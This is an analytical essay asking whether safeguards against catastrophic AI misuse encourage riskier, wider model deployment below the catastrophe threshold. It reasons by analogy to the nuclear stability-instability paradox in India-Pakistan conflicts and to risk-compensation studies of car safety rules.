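# Do Safeguards Against AI Catastrophe Encourage Riskier Deployment Below the Catastrophe Threshold?

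## The question and the ideas it draws on

The companies that build the most capable AI models put special protections around a few abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, because misuse of those abilities could kill a great many people. But if a company's managers feel sure that these protections rule out a catastrophe, they may release stronger models sooner and more widely, and the ordinary failures of those models will do more damage. Hardly anyone has studied this possibility directly for AI, but older work on nuclear strategy, road safety and medicine examines similar effects. The best known is the stability-instability paradox, the political scientist Glenn Snyder's claim that stability at the level of nuclear war makes lower-level conflict more likely.

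A company might develop a model that knows enough biology to worry its own staff. It holds the model back, builds a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and spends some weeks attacking the filter. Once satisfied, it releases the model to everyone. Nobody makes a weapon with it, but the model still sometimes gets a drug dose wrong, writes code with security holes, or deletes the wrong files when it works unattended. These failures now affect a hundred million people who would otherwise have kept using an older, weaker model, and some of them give the new model more important tasks than they would have given the old one. The filter worked as intended, but it is much less clear whether it also caused the extra wrong doses and lost files.

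There is a real case of a company holding models back. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. A misuse classifier, like the filter in the example, is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Amodei was describing caution, but his words also imply that Anthropic will release the models once the classifiers improve.

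### Thresholds, safeguards and commitments

A catastrophe threshold is the level of harm at which a company must add special safeguards, under its own published policy or under a law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Companies mostly write their thresholds as model capabilities, because nobody can measure a disaster that has not happened. One Anthropic threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

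Moderate harm is real harm below that threshold. The term describes a single event, so the total across many events can still be large. If a bad answer costs one person $100, ten million such answers cost a billion dollars, yet they may never cross a threshold designed for single disasters.

A catastrophe safeguard is a measure meant to prevent the worst outcomes. Examples include misuse filters, security controls that stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the ability to shut a system down.

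Companies set out most of this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, and nine include conditions for halting it. The policies usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, a language model developer, also covers illegal discrimination and insecure code, which most of the others leave out. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

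Many frameworks centre on a conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model whose knowledge of biology could help people create dangerous weapons, in which case the company should introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Such a promise specifies which safeguards must exist before a release, but not whether the release is wise once they do, or how much moderate harm would be too much.

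### Why moderate harm might rise after a safeguard arrives

If moderate harm rises in the year after a company installs its filter, there are at least five possible explanations, and the filter is a cause in only four of them.

One idea is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer. The standard example is the economist Sam Peltzman's claim that drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, define risk compensation by behaviour, as one action that lowers the probability of a bad event and induces another action that raises it. They distinguish this from risk homeostasis, the psychological theory that people act to keep perceived risk at a level they prefer. Risk compensation doesn't require people to aim for a particular level of risk or to make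 a mistake. The managers in the example may judge the filter correctly and choose to give up some of the added safety by releasing more widely.

Safeguards can encourage riskier deployment only if developers were holding something back. Binding restraint is the state in which fear of harm keeps an actor well below the level of activity it would otherwise choose. A company that already releases models as fast as it can train them has little left to release when a filter arrives, so there is little room for risk compensation, whereas a company withholding a finished model out of fear has much more room. In AI governance, the worry that safeguards will encourage riskier deployment is also called the "dangerous valley problem". *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposes as one remedy a licensing regime in which regulators could block deployments that carry more risk than society is willing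 to accept. The proposal assumes that the level of risk that suits a developer differs from the level that suits everyone else.

That gap is close to moral hazard, which is taking more risk because someone else will bear the losses. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner and Merk (2019) object to loose use of the term in debates about cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They note that in economics it usually refers to adverse incentives between two parties, as when one insures the other. By that standard, a misuse filter is not a source of moral hazard in itself, since it doesn't shift losses onto anyone. But it can expose existing moral hazard by removing a danger the company shares and leaving dangers that fall mostly on other people. A catastrophe would probably ruin the company along with its victims, whereas wrong doses and lost files mainly harm users.

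With a false sense of security, by contrast, people take more risk because they believe a safeguard works better than it does. Writers often confuse these ideas. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article about search engines that could spot signs of illness in what people type, treats "risk compensation" and "moral hazard" as synonyms, but the danger it describes is false security. People who know about the screening may stay away from the doctor because they expect an alert, although the search engine can hardly detect illness in someone who never types in a symptom. The AI equivalent would be a user who hears that a model has passed strict safety tests and concludes that its medical advice is sound.

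The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information corrects a false sense of security but does not reduce accurate risk compensation. Liability addresses the cause of moral hazard by making the company pay for the harm its model does to others, but it would not help a company that sincerely overrates its filter.

Moderate harm can also rise without anyone feeling safer or bolder. If a framework forbids releasing a model until a filter exists, building the filter lifts the ban. METR quotes OpenAI's rule: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. Anthropic says it hoped its own policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models". The two models Anthropic released in June 2026 show the effect. According to the Center for AI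 Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the public got Claude Fable 5, while Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organizations.

Whether the filter counts as a cause of harm under such a rule depends on which alternative we compare it with. With the rule but no filter, the company would have kept the model internal, so the filter caused the release. With neither, the company might have released the model months earlier, in which case the rule and the filter together delayed the moderate harm. Critics of a framework tend to make the first comparison, and its defenders the second.

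The filter is not to blame for a lesser harm if the threshold never covered that harm and the company would have released the model anyway. For example, a filter for questions about pathogens does not affect answers about drug doses. Wrong doses would increase because more people were using a stronger product, and removing the filter would not prevent any of them. Anthropic openly states that its policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. One can fairly criticize the policy for that omission.

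Competition is another possible explanation for riskier deployment. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), AI companies have been loosening their guardrails in the race to be first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real", though he thinks companies can also raise one another's standards. A company under that pressure would release more whether or not it had a new filter. Still, evidence of competition does not rule out risk compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance, argues that risk compensation can arise without competition and that competition often increases it.

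### How much of a safety gain can disappear

Offset is the share of a safety gain that risk compensation cancels. In an invented example, a company's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does a million units of harm, so the expected harm from catastrophe is 1,000 units a year. Its ordinary failures cause another 500. A safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm from it to 200 units, a gain of 800. The offset depends on how far the company then widens its release.

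| Situation | Expected catastrophic harm | Moderate harm | Total | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | |
| Safeguard, same release | 200 | 500 | 700 | none |
| Safeguard, somewhat wider release | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | partial (50%) |
| Safeguard, much wider release | 200 | 1,300 | 1,500 | full (100%) |
| Safeguard, wider release still | 200 | 1,700 | 1,900 | more than full (150%) |

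The arithmetic is easy because the example puts both kinds of harm on one scale. This is fairly realistic for cars, since better brakes and faster driving affect the same crashes, and the deaths can be counted. With AI, the safeguard makes a rare disaster less likely, while riskier deployment causes more common mishaps. Someone who thinks human extinction is worse than any number of lost files will never conclude that the extra mishaps fully offset the safeguard's benefit. The table also keeps catastrophic harm at 200 in every row after the safeguard, although a wider release gives more people the chance to look for ways around the filter. It also leaves out benefits such as correct diagnoses and working code, which increase when more people use a better model, so a rise in total harm does not prove that people are worse off.

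### Three questions for any case

To find out whether a safeguard backfired, one has to ask:

1. Did protection against the worst outcome improve?
2. Did lesser risk-taking rise because of it?
3. Was the net result worse?

Testing can partly settle whether protection improved. A company can pay people to attack its filter and count how often they get through, but it cannot count the catastrophes that did not happen. A safeguard might also make the worst outcome worse even while it works as designed. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, illustrates this with a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, so she falls from a height that could kill her instead of from four feet. Similarly, if stronger AI systems fail more badly, and safety measures only delay the first failure until the systems are stronger, the measures do harm. This differs from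 the worry about moderate harm, in which the disaster becomes less likely but something smaller gets worse.

The net effect is the sum in the table. Calculating it requires knowing which harm the safeguard caused, because harm that would have happened anyway should not be counted against it.

Causation is the hardest part to establish, and the face-mask study shows how it can be done. Aranguren and colleagues had experimenters ask pedestrians in Paris for directions, with and without a mask, and recorded how close people came in more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask, and the researchers could attribute the difference to the mask because they decided when it was worn. A virtual-reality experiment with 64 people suggested that a changed estimate of the danger was the reason, since participants whose estimate did not change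 showed no clear tendency to come closer. The team then put the results into a model of contagion. Standing closer offset only part of the masks' protection, even when they assumed that masks only halve the risk and that people come 15 centimetres closer.

Nobody can assign filters to AI companies in this way. There are few such companies, and each chooses when to adopt a safeguard, often when it has a stronger model to sell. The number of users is growing anyway, and rivals are releasing models of their own. The companies' stated reasons help only somewhat, because a company has reason to credit its safeguards whether or not they determined its decision. More can be learned from cases where a company adds a safeguard without a new model, releases a stronger model without a new safeguard, or delays a release because a safeguard proved weaker than its builders expected. Anthropic's pause of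 November 2026 is one of these delays. It is fairly good evidence that the state of a filter can determine when a model is released, but it doesn't show how much moderate harm follows the release.

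## Nuclear deterrence and limited war between India and Pakistan

Glenn Snyder published his argument in 1965, with Europe in mind. Western planners believed that the Soviet Union and its allies had the stronger armies there, so the United States had threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. The threat was believable while the Soviet Union could do little damage to American cities in return. As the Soviet arsenal grew, carrying out the threat became national suicide, and it was no longer clear what would deter a conventional (non-nuclear) attack.

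### How nuclear stability could make small wars easier to start

If enough of each side's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the other's cities, neither side gains anything by striking first, and strategists call the nuclear balance stable. As Kurita describes in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, leaders on both sides then see that starting a nuclear war would be suicidal, even in reply to an invasion. The side with the stronger army can therefore expect its opponent to fight back with only conventional weapons, and in that kind of war it has the advantage. Kurita quotes Snyder, who wrote that two such rivals "will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war" than if the balance were unstable.

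Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 10 units, expects to lose 4 in the fighting, and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If it thinks an attack has a 1-in-100 chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected loss from nuclear war is 10, the total expected loss is 14, and it doesn't attack. If better-protected missiles on both sides cut that chance to 1 in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5 and the attack looks worthwhile.

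Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, stated the claim more generally in 1984. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, quotes his rule that a balance that is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war "will become less stable at lower levels of violence". But in a later essay Jervis wrote that nuclear war could also come without anyone choosing it, through "inadvertence, loss of control, or irrationality". If he was right, the chance of escalation in the example never falls to zero, and even a leader who is sure that no sane opponent would use nuclear weapons has some reason to fear a small war.

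The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, but Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that this doesn't refute Snyder, because the United States worked hard to restore the danger of escalation. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, put nuclear weapons where it would have to use them or lose them to an invader, and planned limited nuclear strikes that it might be willing to carry out. Kurita mentions two other possibilities: Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade, and even a slight risk of nuclear war may have been enough to deter them. Since the theory predicts an attack unless someone prevents it, and the Western alliance was trying to prevent one, the long peace in Europe is weak evidence for or against the theory.

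### The Kargil war of 1999

South Asia offers a better test because the smaller attacks did happen there. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, a Himalayan region divided between them by a military boundary called the Line of Control. Pakistan, unlike India, would not accept this division as permanent. Both countries could probably assemble nuclear weapons by the late 1980s, and both tested them openly in May 1998.

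Less than a year later, Pakistani soldiers, supported by civilian insurgents, crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and dug in on the mountain peaks. According to Kapur, they seized a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten India's supply routes in Kashmir. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were all irregular fighters.

The planners made three assumptions. They thought the high ground would give their forces a local advantage, and Indian troops did find it extremely hard to dislodge them. They wrongly expected foreign governments to step in and press India to negotiate over Kashmir. They also believed that Pakistan's open nuclear status would deter India from replying with a full-scale war. In 1965 India had answered an attack on Kashmir by widening the war to other parts of the border, but this time it ruled that out and concentrated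 on retaking the peaks. It raised its force in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July.

The fighting caused more than 1,000 battle deaths, enough for political scientists to count it as a war. It was the first between the two countries in 28 years. It ended in July 1999, when Pakistan withdrew under a US-brokered arrangement. President Bill Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in encouraging talks on Kashmir. Pakistan had lost hundreds of soldiers and was isolated abroad. The quarrel between its army and civilian government contributed to a coup that October.

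It is harder to say how much of this was caused by nuclear weapons. In *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, a study for the US government based on the press and on interviews in both countries, Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001) say Pakistan's likely motives were to avenge its defeat by India in 1971, respond to India's occupation of the Siachen glacier, revive a flagging insurgency in Kashmir, and exploit its newly confirmed nuclear capability. They caution that nobody could yet establish the real reasons with any certainty. The Indian government's review committee was less hesitant, and Krepon quotes its finding that the nuclear tests left room for conventional war up to a threshold, "which margin was exploited by Pakistan".

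The timing gives the committee some support. For most of the 1990s Pakistan only backed militants in Kashmir, and it sent its own army across the Line only after the tests. But Pakistan had also fought for Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before either country had the bomb, and Kurita notes that some scholars doubt the paradox for this reason. Pakistan had been trying to take Kashmir for fifty years, which is enough to explain why it tried again. Nuclear weapons can explain at most the timing and the kind of attack.

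### Whether safety or danger encouraged Pakistan

Kargil also fits Snyder's reasoning badly because Pakistan, which attacked, had the weaker army, whereas planners in Europe expected the stronger side to attack. India had about twice as many active troops and, given some weeks to gather them, could have driven deep into Pakistan. If everyone had been confident that such a war would stay conventional, Pakistan would have taken a terrible risk by provoking it.

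Kapur therefore argues the reverse, that Pakistan could risk a small attack because India knew a large war might well turn nuclear. The invented numbers from earlier can also describe India's choice. If India values a crushing reply at 10, expects to lose 4 by making it, and sees a 1-in-100 chance of nuclear war, it limits its response, and Pakistan is fairly safe in taking a few peaks. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, India retaliates with full force, and Pakistan does better not to take them.

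| Chance that a full-scale war turns nuclear | Stronger side wants to move the border (Cold War Europe) | Weaker side wants to move the border (Kashmir) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Stronger side can attack | Stronger side can hit back hard, so the weaker side holds off |
| Substantial | Stronger side holds off | Stronger side limits its reply, so the weaker side can make small attacks |

Kapur adds that the small attack itself must be unlikely to set off a nuclear war at once, or nobody would dare to make it. So Pakistan needed some stability at low levels of conflict and some instability at higher levels.

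His best evidence comes from Pakistani officials. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began large-scale support for the Kashmir insurgency, told him that senior army officers thought India "could not resort to conventional war" because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that recognition of this had deterred India. Both were speaking in 2004, when they had reason to make past policy sound well calculated, and Bhutto had not been in office during the Kargil war. India's conduct is more independent evidence. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, an article on the crises of 1999 and 2001–02, attributes India's refusal to cross the Line of Control to nuclear deterrence and rejects American intervention and worry about India's image as explanations.

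The two readings can't both be right about Kargil, because they attribute opposite beliefs to the planners about how a full-scale war would end. They also differ on what decides a limited conflict. On Snyder's reading, nuclear weapons don't affect the outcome and the better army wins, whereas on Kapur's, the side more willing to risk nuclear war has the advantage. The start of the war fits Kapur's reading better, because Pakistan attacked despite being weaker and India held back. The evidence from the end is more mixed, because fear of escalation confined the war to the mountains, but India's growing numbers and American diplomacy then worked against Pakistan.

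### The fighting of May 2025

Kurita points out that this kind of shield is limited, because a weaker country might rationally use nuclear weapons if an invasion threatened its survival, but would hardly do so over a proportionate response to its own attack. This leaves the stronger country some room to strike back, and after Kargil, India began to think it had a lot of room. An Indian officer told Kapur that many policymakers had come to believe that "Pakistan will not use nuclear weapons until it is half gone."

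On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and most foreign governments accepted this, although India released little evidence. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed. On 7 May India struck nine sites, including two in Pakistani Punjab, deeper inside the province than any it had attacked since the 1971 war. India said it had hit only terrorist infrastructure, and it did not strike Pakistani military targets that day. Pakistan shot down several Indian jets, with good evidence for up to four. That night Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. Over the next days India hit radars and air defences, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional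 warheads, which it had never used against India before. Fewer than 200 people had died when a ceasefire took hold on 10 May, with the United States playing a major part in the final hours.

Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the May 2025 conflict the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil, while BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* ranks it as the most severe confrontation since 1971. Whether it was more severe than Kargil depends on the measure. Kargil killed at least five times as many people, but the weapons used in 2025 reached much further into both countries.

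The episode partly fits Kapur's account. His reasoning implies that if Indian leaders had become less afraid of nuclear war, they would punish Pakistan harder, and they did. It also implies that Pakistan would become more cautious, because its nuclear weapons protected it less. If Pakistan did sponsor the Pahalgam attack, it hadn't become more cautious, even though India had already responded with force to attacks on its troops in 2016 and 2019. Perhaps the sponsors misjudged India, or had less control over the gunmen than India assumes. Either way, greater confidence that a war would stay limited seems to have encouraged India, the stronger side, without restraining Pakistan.

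India also struck Nur Khan air base, which a Reuters report in BusinessWorld places just over a mile from the headquarters responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Christopher Clary, the political scientist who wrote the Stimson Center's account, told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen this as more threatening than India intended. Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort nuclear crises into four types according to the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and leaders' control over escalation. In 2025 leaders had real but imperfect control, since both governments tried to keep their strikes proportionate but the other side's actions sometimes surprised them. BASIC attributes the ceasefire to each side's confidence that the other would not force it into humiliation or nuclear war, a confidence that rests on their shared fear of such a war.

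India and Pakistan have not fought a nuclear war, and since 1971 they have not fought a conventional war on the scale of that year's. But they fought at Kargil and again in 2025, and there has been a long insurgency that Pakistan might have supported even without nuclear weapons. The deaths so far don't settle whether nuclear weapons made the two countries worse off on balance, because most of the harm may lie in the risk of escalation. Bhutto spoke of hundreds of millions dying in a nuclear war. If such a war killed 100 million people, a crisis with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing it would have an expected death toll of 1,000, about the same as Kargil's.

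More frequent crises can even cancel out the protection that secure arsenals provide against nuclear war. Suppose secure arsenals halve the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, but the rivals now have three crises a decade instead of one. With one crisis a decade, the chance of nuclear war per decade would have fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent. With three, it is about 3 percent. The extra crises add about 2 percentage points of risk, twice the reduction from secure arsenals, which is an offset of roughly 200 percent. Nobody knows the true numbers for South Asia, but the Stimson Center's account predicts that crises there will keep becoming more severe, and *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) describes the 2025 fighting as a significant expansion of conventional conflict below the nuclear threshold.

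### Statistical tests

Evidence from India and Pakistan alone can't show whether nuclear weapons generally make small conflicts more common. Political scientists have therefore compared pairs of states, called dyads, in which neither, one or both have nuclear weapons.

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, but that the odds of war dropped steeply when both had them. He also reported evidence that nuclear weapons promote stability at the strategic level while allowing more conflict below it, and he took the results together as support for the stability-instability paradox.

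*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) set out to correct the suspiciously large estimate that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In an earlier summary of their replication, Bell and Miller had traced the figure to a computational error. Their 2015 analysis pooled observations of all pairs of states over time. It found that pairs with two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars and did not differ significantly in low-level conflict. These findings undercut both halves of the paradox, which holds that nuclear weapons make war between two nuclear states less likely but low-level conflict more likely.

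Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons. They attribute this to nuclear states expanding their interests, not to weak states using nuclear weapons to shield themselves while attacking. This result may not hold. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of their data, criticizes the pooling of very different pairs of states in one regression and reports that, with other methods, the emboldening effect was fragile but a deterrent effect was robust.

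One reason for the disagreement is that there are so few cases. The Stimson Center's account lists only three in which nuclear states fought each other directly in serious, deadly clashes: the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969, Kargil and May 2025. How a study treats a single case can therefore change its answer. A study with so few cases could also easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "not significantly different" is weak evidence of no effect.

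In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) include indirect conflicts, which earlier datasets had overlooked, giving them more cases to analyze. They find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. This is the best statistical support for the paradox so far, and it fits both the superpowers' proxy wars during the Cold War and Pakistan's support for militants. But it is still a correlation, and might arise because rivals with global ambitions both build nuclear weapons and sponsor proxies.

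These comparisons are also based on whether states have nuclear weapons, whereas Snyder's claim is about how stable the balance is once they do. Two nuclear states with vulnerable arsenals would count as a nuclear pair, although by his reasoning they should be especially careful.

In most present-day rivalries, as in Kashmir but not Cold War Europe, the country unhappy with the status quo has the weaker army. Kurita names one exception, the United States and China. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) compare that rivalry with the Cold War in Europe. They conclude that a limited conventional war is more likely in the seas of East Asia than a land war was in Europe before 1990, and that it could lead to limited use of nuclear weapons. The reasoning is close to Snyder's. The National Interest's *Another Long Peace?* (2018) argues that any war in Europe carried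 an extreme risk of becoming total, which kept both sides cautious, while a clash in East Asia probably wouldn't go so far. This forecast is based on geography and the balance of forces, and no such war has tested it.

### How far the reasoning applies to AI

A misuse filter, like a secure nuclear arsenal, makes the worst outcome look less likely to the people who decide how much risk to take. The calculations about territory also apply to a company that weighs the profit from a release against the chance that its model helps someone kill thousands of people. Kapur stresses that the chance of escalation matters through what leaders believe about it, and the same would be true of managers and the chance of catastrophe. So this step of Snyder's argument applies to AI, but only as ordinary risk compensation, which likewise requires a binding restraint.

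The rest of the nuclear argument depends on the catastrophe remaining possible. A secure arsenal prevents nuclear war by keeping both sides afraid of what they would suffer if they started one, whereas a filter is supposed to remove the danger. Kapur's version therefore has no real counterpart in AI. Pakistan could use the remaining danger to hold off a stronger opponent, but no regulator refrains from fining a company over wrong drug doses for fear that its model will cause a pandemic. India also became more willing to punish Pakistan as its fear of nuclear war faded, whereas regulators and customers may watch a company less closely when they hear that the worst risks are under control.

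The two cases also differ in who bears the harm. Pakistan's army lost soldiers at Kargil, and its government was left isolated. Tellis and colleagues found that the experience had taught Pakistan that operations of this kind did it too much harm, although it still believed in using smaller-scale violence. A company bears little of the moderate harm its model causes unless users leave or sue. Companies therefore have less direct reason to avoid moderate harm, so the same drop in fear of catastrophe could increase risk-taking more among them than between nuclear rivals.

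On the other hand, unlike Pakistan, which meant to hurt India, a developer doesn't mean to hurt its users. A wider release also benefits the people who use the model, whereas India gained nothing when Pakistan seized its peaks. An increase in limited war is therefore much easier to call a loss than an increase in AI use that brings some additional accidents.

Nuclear thresholds are also vague. India held back at Kargil partly because its planners didn't know at what point Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. AI companies write and publish their own thresholds, so a manager can know fairly well which models and harms fall below them. This could make it easier for a company to take risks below an AI threshold than for a state to fight below a nuclear one.

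The escalation analogy applies only partly to AI. A border clash can grow into a nuclear war, but wrong drug doses from an AI system won't grow into a pandemic. In AI, the two levels of harm are connected mainly through scale. If a filter halves the chance that any one attempt at misuse succeeds, but a wider release triples the number of attempts, the overall danger goes up, just as it can when crises become safer but more frequent. A developer can measure part of this risk by testing the filter, whereas India and Pakistan can't rehearse a nuclear crisis repeatedly to see how often it goes wrong.

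The Cold War remedy doesn't transfer to AI. The United States tried to discourage small wars by making them more likely to turn nuclear. The equivalent in AI would be to leave a model able to help with biological weapons so that its makers stay too frightened to release it widely. This would work only on companies that are easily frightened, and it would expose everyone else to the catastrophe. Holding a company liable for moderate harm, or limiting its deployments, could restrain it without weakening the filter.

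## Car safety rules and racing drivers' restraints

Car crashes provide more data than conflicts between nuclear powers, which have seldom fought each other directly. Crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, and officials record every death, so researchers can compare deaths before and after a safety rule, or in states with and without it. They have done this for fifty years and still disagree about how much of the added safety drivers offset by driving less carefully.

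### Peltzman's study of the 1960s rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars. The economics site Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices, assuming that people drove as before.

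Sam Peltzman tested that assumption with US accident data from 1947 to 1972, as described in the literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006). He estimated how the death rate had varied with economic and other conditions before the rules, and used this to predict how many people would have died later without them. About as many people died as he had predicted. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants, but that more pedestrians had died and more nonfatal accidents had happened. His comparison of different places in the same period did not show this pattern.

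Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety for what he called "driving intensity", meaning more speed and thrills. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, turns this into a small model. A driver chooses an accident risk r, and the resulting intensity is S × r, where S is how safe the car is. The driver's satisfaction is intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident, or S × r × (1 − r). If S is 1, the best choice is a risk of 50 percent, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic easy. If engineers double S, a driver who kept to the old intensity would have a risk of only 25 percent. But satisfaction still peaks at a risk of 50 percent whatever S is, so the driver doubles the intensity and is in as much danger as before.

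That is an offset of 100 percent, but it comes from the formula chosen for satisfaction, and other preferences would give other results. Vrolix points out that Peltzman's theory doesn't predict the size of the offset, whereas risk homeostasis implies that it is virtually complete. Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, but accident rates were back at their old level within a year. Swedish drivers evidently took more care while the roads felt dangerous. But the switch was much easier to notice than a better windshield, so it doesn't show how much less careful drivers become when they get one.

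Peltzman's method depends on predicting how many people would have died without the safety devices, and a small error in that prediction can greatly change the result. Suppose 50,000 people die in a year, and engineers think 60,000 would have died without the devices. If the method predicts 50,000, the devices seem to have saved nobody. If the true figure was 55,000, the prediction was only 9 percent too low, but the devices saved half as many people as the engineers thought. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, notes that Peltzman relied on trends in published death figures, and that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from belts and the federal standards. Motorcyclists' deaths had also risen, but motorcycling was growing quickly, so more riders would have died even if car drivers had not changed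 their behavior. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the same basic model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of offsetting behavior.

David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, objects on Econlib that faster driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. Peltzman asked only whether the rules saved lives, so even a full offset would not prove that drivers were worse off. Pedestrians, however, would have borne more of the danger without saving any time.

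### Seat belt laws

A car's seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die after a belt law. The protection belts give to people inside the car can't mask that increase. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state adopted a belt law in that period, in different years.

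Cohen and Einav couldn't just compare belt use with deaths, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful. So they used only the changes in belt use that seat-belt laws had produced. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, which the police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else, raised it by 11. Each extra percentage point of use saved about 136 lives a year and had no significant effect on deaths outside the car. When Cohen and Einav didn't correct for people buckling up more in dangerous conditions, they reproduced some of the earlier findings in favour of risk compensation. They think the same bias also explains why Garbacz, in later work, found that higher belt use went with more deaths.

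Still, belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal estimate was 5,536. Careless driving might explain part of the gap, but then one would expect more pedestrian deaths. Another likely reason is that cautious people, who were already less likely to crash, are more willing to obey a belt law.

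*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Stronger laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, and most estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside the car. But when populous states were given more weight, moving from a weaker to a stronger law was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four estimates, so a small offset remains possible.

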